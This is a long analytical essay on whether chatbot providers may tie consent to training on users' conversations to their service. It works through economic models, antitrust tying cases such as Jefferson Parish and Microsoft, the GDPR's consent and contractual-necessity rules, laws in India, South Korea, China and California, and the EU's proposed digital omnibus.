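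Condorelli and Padilla discuss keeping the dominant company out of the secondary market, banning it from combining the data, making it share the data with competitors, and letting users move their data elsewhere. Padilla prefers the ban on combining data because he thinks it is least likely to damage incentives. He and Condorelli would apply it only to the company that dominates the primary market. If the ban covered both companies, Fitbit couldn't use its tracker data to enter advertising either, and where that data is essential for entry, advertisers would be no better off.

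Langus and Lipatov think the model is far too narrow to justify regulation. They raise several objections in a paper published by the research network CESifo with funding from Facebook.

- Most digital markets both collect and use data, so it is hard to say which is primary and which is secondary.
- Data isn't a prize with a single winner. Two companies can collect it from different customers, or from the same customers if they use both services.
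- Fitbit should already have data from its existing customers, and winning new ones would take Google time.
- Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook are more plausible challengers to Google in advertising than Fitbit, with or without the tracker data.
- A monopolist usually passes some of the benefit of better data on to customers, and a ban on combining data would remove that benefit.

They also show that forced data sharing can backfire. In their small model, two monopolists enter each other's markets because each wants the other's data. If the law lets them buy that data cheaply, each can stay in its own market and keep its monopoly.

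Their most damaging point is that more than one company can win the data, especially with chatbots, since a rival can train on its own users' conversations. This weakens the case for a general ban, but the mechanism could still work where a company controls data that others can't get, such as the contents of a dominant mail service. Langus and Lipatov also claim that entry of this kind usually helps competition. They cite a study of 42 such entries, in which the newcomer displaced the incumbent in only four and failed in eight. That is decent evidence that incumbents usually survive, but it doesn't show on what terms their customers gave up data.

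### Three users and one training clause

Tying data to a service can waste value that giving customers a choice would preserve, even when there is no rival to exclude. Suppose three people, A, B and C, want a chatbot, and each costs €3 a month to serve. Each one's data is worth €4 to the company. A is the customer from the earlier example.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the service to the user | €10 | €6 | €3 |
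| Harm to the user from training | €7 | €2 | €1 |
| Worth of the user's data to the company | €4 | €4 | €4 |

If the service is free and training is compulsory, all three accept, because the service benefits each of them more than the training harms them. If training is a separate request with no reward, nobody agrees, since each would be harmed and get nothing in return. The company then loses €9 and would probably close the service or start charging. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to platforms where people sell creative work. It assumes that an unpaid opt-out would leave creators with no reason to share, so its model without payment makes training a condition of using the platform. Real people are less calculating, and many leave a setting on because they never look at it.

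The company could also let people choose between paying €3 and giving data. A pays, since €3 is less than €7. B and C give data.

| | A gains | B gains | C gains | Company gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, training compulsory | €3 | €4 | €2 | €3 | €12 |
| Free, training optional and unpaid | €10 | €6 | €3 | −€9 | €10 |
| Everyone pays €3, no training | €7 | €3 | €0 | €0 | €10 |
| Pay €3 or allow training | €7 | €4 | €2 | €2 | €15 |

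The choice beats the tie by €3, the amount by which the harm to A exceeds the worth of her data to the company. Her yes under the tie was sensible, since it left her €3 better off than without the service. It showed that the service was worth more to her than the harm, but not that her data was worth more to the company than the harm to her. The non-worseness argument leaves out the loss from the tie because it compares the tie only with having no service.

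We learn more from B's yes when he could have paid instead. He gave his data to save €3, so the harm to him must be less than €3. The most informative fee is €4, which is what the data is worth to the company, because people then refuse exactly when training would harm them more than it would benefit the company. At €3, someone whose harm was €3.50 would pay to withhold data that the company values at €4.

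Whether A has a real choice depends on the size of the fee. Any fee between €2 and €7 leads to the same decisions and the same total of €15, and only moves money between A and the company. Above €7, A allows training rather than pay, so the effect is the same as tying. In its 2004 case against Microsoft for tying its media player to Windows, the European Commission ordered Microsoft to offer Windows without the player and forbade a discount for taking both. Discussing this case, Choi and Jeon note that a large enough discount has the same effect as selling only the bundle.

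At €3 the company earns less than it did from the tie, so it would resist. At €5 it earns €4 instead of €3, and A still gains €5 instead of €3. A company that knew these numbers would offer the choice without being told to, and some companies do sell a version without data use. Others may not, because running a payment system costs money or because users don't notice the clause. If A doesn't think about training when she signs up, the company loses no goodwill from the tie, but a price next to the word "training" would make her think about it.

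Competition also affects what a yes reveals. A rival that charged €3 and didn't train would win A at once. Someone who knows about such a rival and still accepts a training clause gives better evidence that she doesn't much mind it. When every provider has the same clause, her acceptance shows only that she would rather have a chatbot on those terms than none.

### Who pays when people can refuse

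Giving people a real choice doesn't help everyone. In Luo and colleagues' model, a platform sells creators' work alongside AI content trained on that work. Compared with requiring creators to allow training for free, sharing AI revenue with those who opt in raises creators' earnings and total surplus, but consumers end up worse off and the platform earns less.

The compulsory arrangement gave creators some leverage, because a creator who left took her data with her. The platform therefore kept the price of human work low enough for her to make sales and stay. Once it could pay her for data directly, it raised that price, and AI replaced all the sales of the lower-quality creator, who stayed on as a supplier of training data. A creator has this leverage only if her leaving hurts the platform, because a licence expires or the platform loses her new work. Someone whose chats have already been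 used to train a finished model has much less leverage.

*The Source of Data Value* (Liu, Lu and Wang, 2026) studies an online marketplace that sells shoppers' data to competing sellers, who use it to set personal prices. When shoppers must hand over data to use the marketplace, a seller may buy it mainly out of fear that a competitor will have it. The marketplace can then charge for data that lowers the sellers' total revenue. When shoppers can refuse and still buy anonymously, that fear disappears, because nobody gives data to a single seller for no benefit. Only data that raises the sellers' revenue is then worth selling.

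Shoppers can still lose if nearly everyone was already buying, because sellers may raise the price for anonymous customers and make refusing expensive. Liu and colleagues find that capping the anonymous price at what sellers would charge if they collected no data protects every shopper. The model is about prices rather than AI training, but the option to refuse would be weakened in the same way if a chatbot gave people who refused a worse service or a higher bill.

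### When one person's data reveals another

The three users so far affect only themselves, but in practice people's data overlaps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises two economic models of this, by Bergemann and colleagues and by Acemoglu and colleagues. A platform that knows a lot about one person can predict things about similar people who told it nothing. Each disclosure makes the next person's data less valuable and gives her less reason to protect her privacy, so people share more than is good for them as a group.

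Suppose B is A's brother and his chats mention her illness. If he gives his data, A suffers €3 of her €7 harm even if she withholds hers. If B and C give data and A pays €3, she now gains only €4, and the total falls from €15 to €12, the same as under the tie. The total would be highest, at €13, if only C gave data. But B has no reason to refuse, because he bears only €2 of the harm and his sister bears the rest.

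A's own yes also tells us less about how much she minds. She suffers the €3 harm even if she never opens an account, so joining under the tie adds only €4. She would therefore accept it for any service worth more than €4 to her, even one worth less than the full €7 harm. Someone who reasons that her data is already out there may be making a good decision for herself, but a company that cites millions of such decisions as proof that people don't mind has misread them.

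*Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) concludes that lawmakers who want to address harms to others generally need mandatory rules, because changing the default only changes what each person decides for herself. This applies to B, who would agree under any default. A separate request with a fair price fixes the problem with A's data but not the problem with B's.

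Spillovers can also be good, since a model that learns from A's questions may answer other people's better. If her data were worth at least €3 to other users, on top of the €4 to the company, training on it would be worth the harm overall, but she would still bear that harm for other people's benefit. The economic models that predict too much sharing mainly cover what data reveals about others, and they don't show whether the good or bad spillovers are larger for AI training.

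### What bundling saves

The case for bundling is partly right. In the example, B's and C's data is worth more to the company than it costs them, and it pays for their service. Banning the exchange of data for service and charging everyone €3 would cut the total to €10, which is less than under the tie.

Langus and Lipatov list the ordinary savings from selling things together, such as lower production costs, fewer transactions and more convenience, and add that data from one service can improve another. In *Not Ready for Prime Time?* (2005), a survey of the economics of bundling, Kobayashi complains that most models leave out the obvious reasons companies bundle. The three-user example has the same flaw, since it assumes that offering the choice is free. If billing A and keeping her chats out of training together cost more than €3, the tie would be better overall.

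The saving from better service depends on the business. In *Digital Privacy*, Fainmesser, Galeotti and Momot (2022) model a company whose data collection improves its service but also attracts people who want to misuse the data. A company that earns its money mainly from data collects more than one that earns it from use, but it also protects the data better, since a leak would drive users away. Users do better with the data-driven company if collection improves the service a lot for them, and worse if it improves the service only a little. Because either kind of company can collect too much or too little, the paper suggests combining a minimum standard of protection with a tax on the data a company stores.

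Most of these savings come from using the data of people who don't mind, so a company can keep them while letting everyone else refuse. Convenience is a weak reason to make people agree, because one extra question at sign-up takes a few seconds. The cost of separating the data is a better reason, but it varies between services. It can't be very high for OpenAI, which already offers chat history without training. It may be higher for a service that can't work without storing and analysing what people give it.

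## How to tell whether AI training is separate from the service

A provider can also argue that it isn't tying training to its service, because training is part of running a chatbot just as a steering wheel is part of a car. Competition courts have often had to decide whether a seller was offering one product or two, and a related question in European data protection law is what a contract really requires.

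### Separate demand

East Jefferson Hospital, near New Orleans, had agreed to get all its anaesthesia from one firm, so it turned away an anaesthetist, Edwin Hyde, who then sued. The hospital argued that it sold a single package. In *Jefferson Parish Hospital District No. 2 et al. v. Hyde* (1984), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the number of products depends on the demand for them, however closely they work together. A tie can exist only if enough people want anaesthesia separately from other hospital services to make it efficient to offer it that way.

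Anaesthesia could be a separate product from surgery even though surgical patients need it. The Court had earlier found ties between products where one was useless without the other, such as salt machines and salt. It treated anaesthesia as separate because East Jefferson billed for it separately, patients and surgeons often asked for particular anaesthetists, and other hospitals often let them choose. Hyde still lost, because 70% of the parish's patients went to other hospitals, so East Jefferson had little power to force anything on patients.

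This test needs some adjustment for a chatbot, because the customer supplies the tied product, which is conversation data. American lawyers call this reciprocal dealing, and some courts have treated coerced versions much like ties. The test then becomes whether AI companies want conversation data for its own sake and whether people want a chatbot without training. Both are true, because companies pay contractors to write and rate conversations, and some users turn training off and keep chatting.

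One of the Court's footnotes gives providers a better argument. When a shop lets a customer pay later, the credit may be so inseparable from the price that there is only one product. A provider could likewise say that people pay for a free chatbot with their data. That argument doesn't work for subscribers, who have already paid. Calling training the price is also different from calling it part of the product, because a company could charge another price instead.

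Bundling AI training with a service isn't illegal just because the two are separate products. The American rule on tying protects competition in the market for the tied product, and someone who lets OpenAI train on her conversations can still give the same conversations to a rival.

### When software absorbs another product

In United States v. Microsoft (2001), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered whether Microsoft had illegally tied its web browser to Windows. The judges treated the separate-demand test as a shortcut for weighing the savings from bundling against the value of choosing each part separately. Bundling saves people trouble, so if many still shop for the parts separately, they must value the choice more than the savings. If every seller without market power bundles the parts, the savings are probably large, and a court should treat the bundle as one product.

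The judges worried that this shortcut relies on past buying habits. The first carmaker to build in a starter motor might have seemed to be tying two products, because people were still buying starter motors separately. So the judges declined to apply the usual near-automatic ban to the tie between Windows, a platform for other software, and the browser. They sent the claim back for a trial court to weigh the benefits against the harms, but the government dropped it before that happened. Google's argument that search and its AI answers are one product raises the same issue.

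Training on chats is a much weaker example of integration than the browser built into Windows, which was useful on the day someone bought the computer. When the woman in Lyon asks about her lease, the model that answers her has already been trained, so training on her question can only affect a later model.

Industry custom doesn't do much to help providers show that training is part of the service. Training by default is nearly universal among the services Pandit and colleagues studied, but users can opt out. Similarly, the trial court in the browser case noted that rival operating systems came in versions without a browser or let people avoid or remove it. Custom is also less informative here than it was for browsers, because a company can't win many customers by leaving out a clause that few people read.

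### Microsoft's media player in Europe

Fortune's *Full text EU judgment against Microsoft* (2007) reproduces the ruling in which the EU's Court of First Instance (now the General Court) upheld the European Commission's 2004 decision on Windows and its media player. The Commission had to show that the two were separate products, that Microsoft dominated the market for Windows, that customers couldn't get Windows without the media player, and that the tie foreclosed competition. The tie also had to lack an objective justification.

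The judges rejected Microsoft's argument that nobody wanted an operating system that couldn't play media, because people may want two things together but from different sources. European courts had already treated nails as a separate product from nail gun magazines, even though nobody wants a magazine without nails. The judges also didn't accept technical integration as a defence, especially since Microsoft had admitted that no technical constraint required it. Customers paid nothing extra for the media player and didn't have to use it, but that didn't help Microsoft because they still couldn't buy Windows without it.

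EU competition law fits bundled data requests better than US antitrust law, because its ban on tying covers "supplementary obligations", and handing over data is an obligation even if nobody calls it a purchase. In the EU case over Windows Media Player, Microsoft pointed out that the version of Windows without the player, which the European Commission had ordered it to offer, had failed to sell. The court answered that doubts about the remedy didn't prove that Windows and the player were one product. By the same reasoning, a low opt-out rate wouldn't prove that a chatbot and its training are one product.

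Most chatbot providers would still have good defences against a tying claim. The rules on tying apply only to dominant companies, and users who can opt out of training without losing anything can get the service without the tie. Google's "Keep activity" switch is more open to challenge than OpenAI's, because users who turn it off lose their mailbox connection. Even against Google, the Commission would have to show which competitors the arrangement shuts out.

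### What the contract requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company process personal data without consent when this is necessary to perform a contract with the person. In a case about Meta's social networks, the EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), held that the processing must be "objectively indispensable" to something integral to what the company owes the user, so that the company can't deliver the main subject of the contract without it. Improving the service isn't enough, according to *CJEU, Judgment of 4 July 2023, C-252/21, Meta Platforms/Bundeskartellamt*, a summary of the case by the lawyer Thomas Helbing.

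Europe's data protection authorities had already taken a similar position in the consultation draft of the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 2/2019* (2019), which cover online services that rely on this rule. Under the draft, putting a use of data into a contract doesn't make it necessary, and the processing isn't necessary if the company has a realistic, less intrusive way to achieve the same goal. The Board also considered "improving users' experience" too vague a purpose unless the company gives more detail.

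Under the final version of the guidelines, as described in Privacy World's *When is it necessary to process personal data to perform a contract* (2019), a company must assess each service in a contract separately if it could reasonably perform them independently. It must also consider whether an ordinary user would expect the processing. According to Mondaq, the guidelines also generally require a company that relies on the contract to justify processing to stop when the contract ends. This is difficult for training because a model trained on a user's chats is still influenced by them long after the user closes the account.

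Lawyers at Hogan Lovells objected in *The EDPB's Narrow View of Contractual Necessity* that the Board had chosen the narrowest possible interpretation. They have a point, since the Board doubted that even fraud prevention, which most bank customers expect, would usually qualify. But failing the test only means that the company needs another legal ground. OpenAI and Google already rely on legitimate interests for training on ordinary chats, which suggests that they don't regard this training as necessary to the contract.

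This test can give a different answer from the antitrust one. Surgeons can't operate without anaesthesia, but it is a separate product under the antitrust test because patients may want a different anaesthetist. Abuse detection gets the opposite result on each test, since a company could answer one user's question without it, but hardly anyone shops for it separately from a chatbot.

### Whether training improves what the user gets

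OpenAI's label for its training switch, "Improve the model for everyone", is a fair summary of the providers' case. Conversations reveal mistakes that no test designer thought of, such as a misread clause in a French lease. Training on these conversations produces a better model, which users get at no extra charge. People expect software to get better, and companies can hardly improve it without learning how people use it.

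Anthropic surely thought chats were useful for training when it changed its consumer terms in 2025. But it left business customers out of that change, and OpenAI also keeps business customers' data out of training by default. Those customers use the same families of models, and the product they get isn't generally seen as incomplete.

A provider can reply that the business version is good partly because consumers' chats helped to train it, so the company can do without any one customer's data but not without everyone's. But Anthropic built successful versions of Claude while training on consumer chats only if users had opted in. Training on chats by default may well speed up improvement, but a company can run and improve a chatbot without it.

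Any one person's data also contributes very little to the improvement. Suppose a million people use a chatbot, and training on everyone's chats makes it worth €10 a month more to each of them. On average, one person's chats account for a thousandth of a cent of each user's gain. Extra data usually helps less the more a company already has, so suppose that leaving out one person's chats reduces each user's gain by half that amount. If the woman in Lyon refuses training, her own chatbot is then worth a two-thousandth of a cent less to her each month.

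American courts have been unsympathetic to similar arguments about tying one product to another. In *Jefferson Parish*, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to make a tie's legality depend on whether the hospital wanted to improve patient care, and noted that sellers can generally protect quality by setting specifications instead. Similarly, an AI company that wants better data can pay for it instead of bundling consent to training with its service.

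### Free riders

The woman's data is worth almost nothing to her, but it is worth €5 a month to the million users together. The free-rider argument rests on this gap. Someone who puts the harm of training at only €1 would still refuse if she could, because she gets the improved model either way. If everyone did the same, each would lose €10 to avoid a harm of €1. Governments face the same problem with street lighting, and they solve it by taxing everyone.

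Making AI training a condition of the service solves the free-rider problem, but so would paying people for their data. If the company offered €5, someone who puts the harm to her at €1 would accept. Someone who puts it at €7 would refuse, and she would be right to, because using her data would do more harm than good. If the service requires consent to training, she has to accept the harm or leave, and if she leaves, the company loses both the customer and the data. A law that applied to every provider could also require people to contribute, and it could exempt some data, such as conversations about health. So the free-rider argument supports payment or a general law at least as well as it supports making training a condition of the service.

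Providers don't apply the free-rider argument consistently. Business customers use models improved by other people's chats without contributing their own, and providers accept this because those customers pay. A consumer who pays for a subscription and turns training off is doing the same thing. The argument is fairer when applied to someone who uses the free version and refuses training, though the provider could ask her for a fee instead.

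The argument is more convincing when the people who refuse differ from those who agree. If people with serious illnesses opt out more often, the model will learn less about serious illness. A small discount may not change their minds. Medical researchers have a similar problem because they need data from sick people, but hospitals don't normally make treatment conditional on joining a study.

### Sorting the uses of a conversation

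It helps to ask what would happen if a company stopped using one person's conversations for a particular purpose.

| Use | Effect of leaving one person out | Separable from the service? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the current conversation in memory | The chatbot forgets what she said a minute ago | No |
| Detecting abuse | Abusers could exempt themselves | Not by individual choice |
| Personalisation | Her answers become more generic | Depends on what she wants |
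| Training future models | She notices nothing | Yes |
| Advertising | The company may earn less | Yes |

A chatbot's model doesn't store earlier messages by itself. The app usually resends them to the model with each new message, so the company has to keep them for as long as the user wants to continue the conversation.

Letting individuals refuse abuse detection would defeat it, because the people most likely to opt out are the ones the company is looking for. Losing a few people's chats, however, hardly affects AI training. Training an abuse filter on chats falls somewhere in between, but a company could probably do much of that with conversations it has already flagged.

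A company can answer a question without building an advertising profile, even if advertising pays for the service. Regulators thought the contract was unlikely to justify behavioural advertising or service improvement, according to National Law Review. Of the six services Pandit and colleagues studied, only Microsoft's Copilot had terms that allowed the use of conversations for advertising, including profiling.

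Personalisation is a hard case because, unlike training, it changes what the individual user gets and may be why she uses the service. The CJEU doubted that a social network needs to personalise content to provide its service. The National Law Review article *What kinds of processing are necessary for the performance or conclusion of a contract?* asks what could be indispensable if personalisation isn't. The Board had been more flexible, accepting that personalisation can be essential to some services, depending on what the average user expects and whether the company could provide the service without it.

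Users of the same chatbot can expect different things from it, and one user's expectations can change from day to day. Someone who mentions a nut allergy and asks for a month of recipes wants the chatbot to remember the allergy, but she may not want it to remember the rash she asked about the week before. The company also influences expectations through what it calls the product, because "personal assistant" suggests more knowledge of the user than "chatbot" does.

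Whether personalisation requires training depends on how the company does it. A chatbot can save notes about the user and include them with each question, a form of grounding that doesn't change the model's parameters. If it needs a note that the user avoids nuts to suggest suitable recipes, that justifies keeping the note, but not training the next model on it.

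## Laws against making a service conditional on consent

If a chatbot can run without training on a person's chats, its maker can ask for consent to training separately. Several countries have laws that stop a company from withholding a service when someone refuses. But these laws mostly apply only when the company relies on consent, and the big chatbot companies in Europe train on ordinary chats without asking for consent.

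### The European test

The GDPR requires consent to be freely given. Under Article 7(4), anyone deciding whether it was must take "utmost account" of whether the service is conditional on consent to data processing that the contract doesn't need. Under recital 42, one of the explanatory paragraphs that guide the law's interpretation, consent isn't free unless the person has a genuine choice and can refuse or withdraw consent without detriment.

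Recital 43 of the GDPR, as reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Recital 43 Freely given consent*, treats free consent as unlikely where there is a clear imbalance between a person and the organization using their data, for example when the organization is a public authority. It also presumes that consent isn't free if people can't agree separately to different uses of their data where that would be appropriate, or can't get a service without agreeing to a use the service doesn't need.

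Suppose a chatbot company relied on consent and put training, advertising and the service itself behind one "Accept" button. The presumption would apply because the woman in Lyon couldn't accept training and refuse advertising, and also because the chatbot can explain her lease without training on it. Separate tick boxes would let her choose between training and advertising. But if the company would close her account for leaving the training box empty, her consent to training would still not be free.

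Lawyers disagree about how strict the GDPR's rule is. "Utmost account" sounds like a factor to weigh, while "presumed" puts the burden on the company, and neither is a flat ban. Nettesheim (2024) describes Article 7(4) as a "prohibition of tying" and traces its ambiguity to disagreements among the legislators. Regulators tend to read it strictly. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, which applies a nearly identical law, thinks "take it or leave it" consent to personalised advertising is unlikely to be valid.

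This is stricter than most of the philosophical theories. A new chatbot that announces its training in one plain sentence, and has rivals that allow refusal, makes an offer on both Nozick's and Wertheimer's accounts. European regulators would probably still reject consent obtained that way, because they don't count rivals as alternatives. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB 2024) defines an "equivalent alternative" to a service funded by behavioural advertising as another version from the same company. Its 2020 guidelines on consent justify ignoring competitors on the practical ground that a company would otherwise have to monitor the market to know whether its users' consent was still valid. That's a fair point, but it means the law can treat someone as unfree even when she could have switched to a rival in two minutes.

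### The Facebook case

Facebook's terms once let it combine what people did on Facebook with what they did on Instagram, WhatsApp, and outside websites and apps. In February 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, decided that this was an abuse of Facebook's dominant position. According to Fortune (2023), the authority believed users hadn't really consented because they had to accept the terms to use the leading social network. The law firm activeMind.legal reports that the authority prohibited terms that made a private account in Germany conditional on Facebook using data from these other sources without explicit consent.

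The authority treated the terms themselves as the abuse, so it didn't need to build its case on a competitor they had shut out, which is a difficulty in ordinary tying cases. But it did have to apply privacy law, which is another regulator's job. The German court hearing the appeal therefore asked the EU's highest court whether a competition authority may do that.

In July 2023, the CJEU ruled that a national competition authority can find that a company has breached the GDPR, as long as the authority cooperates with the data protection regulators and doesn't depart from their decisions. *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, an academic commentary, suggests that the European Commission could use the same reasoning in its own cases.

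The judges held that a dominant company can still obtain valid consent. Its dominance is an important factor in deciding whether the consent was free, because users may be unable to refuse without detriment and the company may find it easier to impose unnecessary conditions. The company has to prove that the consent was free, so the woman in Lyon wouldn't need to show that someone had pressured her.

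The judges also said that refusal is a real option only if users can reject each unnecessary use of their data individually without giving up the network altogether. In a passage quoted by the International Center for Law & Economics, the court said that the company must therefore offer them, "if necessary for an appropriate fee", an equivalent service without that processing. It is difficult to decide what fee would be appropriate.

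The equivalence requirement is more demanding for AI training than for advertising. An advertising-free social network may differ from the ordinary one because the company can't use the data. A chatbot that doesn't train on a user's chats can be identical to one that does, since training on today's chats only affects a later model. If a company gives a weaker model to people who refuse training, or takes away their chat history, it needs another explanation for the difference.

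Meta withdrew its German appeal in October 2024, after changing its settings to let people keep their accounts on its services separate, and the authority closed the case. That was more than five years after the decision, a long time when AI companies release new models every few months.

### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act turned part of the Facebook decision into a general rule. It binds very large platforms that the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", such as Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper needs the user's consent to combine personal data from a core service, such as a search engine or social network, with data from its other services or from third parties. It also needs consent to use personal data from a core service in another service that it provides separately, or the reverse. The user must have been given a specific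 choice, and the consent must meet the GDPR's standard.

If a user refuses, the company may not ask again for the same purpose for a year. It also can't rely on the contract or on legitimate interests instead of consent, as it might under the GDPR. Google would need a user's consent to merge her search history with her Gemini chats. A chatbot company that the Commission hasn't designated could combine similar data on another legal ground.

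This is close to the remedy Padilla preferred for privacy-policy tying. But each user can lift the ban individually, so it may not prevent the harm to competition that worried him.

### India, South Korea, China and California

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires consent to be free and unconditional, and limits it to the data necessary for the stated purpose. In the Act's example, a person downloads a telemedicine app that asks to process her data for the medical service and to read her phone's contact list, and she agrees to both. Because the contact list isn't necessary for telemedicine, her consent covers only the medical service.

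Consent to the use of more data than the stated purpose requires has no effect, even if the user gave it gladly, so nobody has to work out whether she could have refused. But a lot depends on how the company states its purpose. If it lists "training our models" as a separate purpose, then training data is necessary for that purpose, and the user has to rely on the requirement that consent be "unconditional". The Act also doesn't cover personal data that people have made public themselves, so it wouldn't stop companies from training on their public posts. Under the timetable the government published in November 2025, companies have until May 2027 to comply with the consent rules.

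South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act bars a company from denying service to someone who declines to give more than the minimum data it needs, or who declines optional uses such as marketing. The company may collect only that minimum and must be able to prove it did. It must also ask for consent to separate matters separately, in a form that lets people tell them apart. But the Act permits processing without consent where the company's legitimate interest clearly outweighs the person's rights, and in 2024 the Korean privacy regulator accepted this ground for training AI on publicly available data.

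Article 16 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, forbids companies from refusing someone a product or service for withholding or withdrawing consent, unless the product needs the data. Chinese law has no general ground of legitimate interests, so companies have fewer ways to train on personal data without asking. A 2024 technical standard for generative AI is looser because it calls for an opt-out, with a switch no more than four clicks from the main screen that lets users turn off training on what they type.

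California's Consumer Privacy Act defines consent well but seldom requires it. Accepting broad terms of use doesn't count as consent, and neither does agreement obtained through manipulative design, so few sign-up clicks would qualify. But the Act mainly gives people a right to opt out of the sale or sharing of their data, and a company that trains its own model on its users' chats generally isn't selling or sharing them.

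State regulations require consent for uses that people wouldn't reasonably expect, although a company can change what people expect by telling them in advance. Regulations in force since January 2026 also make companies assess the risks of some kinds of training, such as training for face recognition, but don't give users the right to refuse. The federal medical-privacy rule is stricter about making a service conditional on consent, but it doesn't cover ordinary consumer chatbots.

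### How training avoids the consent rules

The GDPR gives companies six legal grounds for processing personal data, and consent is only one. If a company relies on legitimate interests instead, as OpenAI and Google do for ordinary chats, Article 7(4) does not apply.

In the Facebook case, the CJEU held that a company relying on legitimate interests must tell users which interest it is pursuing, process only the data strictly necessary for it, and check that users' rights don't outweigh it. Processing isn't strictly necessary if the company could reasonably achieve the same thing just as effectively in a less intrusive way. The judges accepted that improving a product might be a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could outweigh users' rights given the scale of Facebook's data use, especially when the user was a child. That doubt is a problem for a training switch called "Improve the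 model for everyone", although the judges were considering a company that followed people across the web.

The European Data Protection Board was more accommodating in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. It accepted that a company can rely on legitimate interests to train a model, and gave a chatbot that assists users as an example of a suitable interest. It said regulators should check whether the company could manage with less personal data and whether people could reasonably expect the training, which depends partly on whether the data was public and how the person came to deal with the company.

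According to the Board, a company can tip the balance in its favour with safeguards, such as waiting between collecting data and training on it, or letting people object in advance without giving reasons. The Board therefore treated an unconditional opt-out as valuable but not compulsory. It also warned that a regulator could order a company to delete a model it developed unlawfully, which is a far more serious threat to an AI company than having to delete one user's chats.

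Meta has tested this ground in court. It planned to start training on Europeans' public posts in 2024 but held off while it dealt with the Irish regulator. It developed a way to object and measures to de-identify the data, then announced in April 2025 that training would begin on 27 May (Freshfields, 2025). Adults could keep their posts out by making their profile private or by objecting (Zankl, 2025), and Meta's notice asked them to object by 26 May (Loschelder, 2025).

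A consumer association in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction. Hamburg's data protection commissioner also opened urgent proceedings to stop the training on Germans' data for at least three months, according to a report by Taylor Wessing (2025). On 23 May the court refused the injunction, and the commissioner then dropped his case. Taylor Wessing considers the court's published reasons an important reference for companies that want to train AI on customer data.

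The judges thought that Meta had no equally effective and less intrusive way to train its models. The posts were already open to anyone, including search engines, and users had two ways to opt out. The GDPR protects health details and other sensitive data more strictly, but the judges reasoned that people who post such data about themselves publicly have chosen to publish it. For other people mentioned in the posts, the judges borrowed an approach from the law on search engines, under which the stricter protection applies once the person asks for it.

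The association also argued that the Digital Markets Act forbids combining Facebook and Instagram posts in one training set. Wojtas and Mecklenburg explain in *Use of personal data for AI Training does not violate DMA* that the court disagreed because it took combining to mean linking data about the same person from different services, which Meta wasn't doing. The judges acknowledged that there was no case law on the point and that they couldn't consult the European Commission in urgent proceedings. Their reading is open to doubt because one purpose of the Act is to stop the largest platforms from accumulating data that rivals can't match, and pooling posts lets them do that whether or not anyone links the posts to a particular user.

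The decision is final, but the court ruled only on an urgent application, based on a provisional view of the facts. The case also concerned public posts, and its reasoning doesn't easily apply to private chats. The woman in Lyon hasn't published what she told ChatGPT about her rash, and search engines can't find it.

The companies' position is probably weakest on health data. Legitimate interests isn't one of the exceptions to the GDPR's ban on processing health data and other sensitive categories. In the Facebook case, the CJEU applied the ban to data that reveals such information about the user or anyone else. A company that trains on a conversation about a rash may therefore need explicit consent, which must also be freely given, so Article 7(4) would apply. The company can try to filter out sensitive conversations, but people mention their health in all sorts of chats, and a filter will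 miss some.

### The digital omnibus

The EU may soon strengthen the companies' position. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Its Article 88c would have confirmed that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI, subject to the usual balancing test. In exchange, according to the industry group EAIF (2026), people would have had a right to object, which companies couldn't override.

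National governments at first rejected the clause in a compromise text of April 2026, Agence Europe (2026) reported, even though the EU's two data protection bodies had supported it with safeguards. On 21 October the Council, which represents the governments, adopted a negotiating position that restored the clause as Article 88bis.

*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the new text would let companies train on personal data without consent, but they would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people affected. Safeguards and the existing right to object under Article 21 would apply to AI processing on any legal ground. Sensitive data would be allowed in a training set only if it got there incidentally. A company that found some would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. This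 would remove much of the problem chatbots have with health data.

The Council's version is worse for users than the Commission's in one important respect, because a company can override an ordinary Article 21 objection by showing compelling grounds, which it couldn't have done under Article 88c.

noyb's *AI* (2026), from the privacy group founded by Max Schrems, calls the change "digital expropriation". The group argues that companies would automatically have an overriding interest in any use of data for AI, and that the added safeguards already apply anyway. It's right about the safeguards, since Article 21 is already law. The claim about an automatic override goes further than Cornelißen's reading, in which the balancing test survives. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, made a more careful version of the argument about the Commission's text. It feared that people could read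 the clause as a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is lawful, which would push consent to the margins.

On the other side, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recommended adopting Article 88c. The best argument for such a clause is that companies already rely on legitimate interests, so writing that practice into law mostly saves them and regulators years of litigation. This argument is stronger for the Commission's version, which gave users something in return.

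None of this is law yet. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, though Germany objected mainly over trade secrets. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions can start only after that. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament had proposed on privacy alone. On 19 November 2026, a broad coalition appealed to the legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

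### Objecting compared with consenting

Under current European law, the two systems treat a user quite differently.

| | Training needs consent | Training rests on legitimate interests |
|---|---|---|
| She does nothing | No training | Training goes ahead |
| What the company must show | That she freely agreed | That its interest isn't outweighed by people's rights |
| Her reasons for refusing | She needs none | They must relate to her particular situation |
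| Can the company overrule her? | No | Yes, on compelling grounds |
| She loses a feature by refusing | Her consent may be invalid | No specific rule |

Many companies offer users more than the rules in the right-hand column require. OpenAI's users, for instance, can use its switch without giving a reason. But a company can withdraw a voluntary option more easily than one the law requires.

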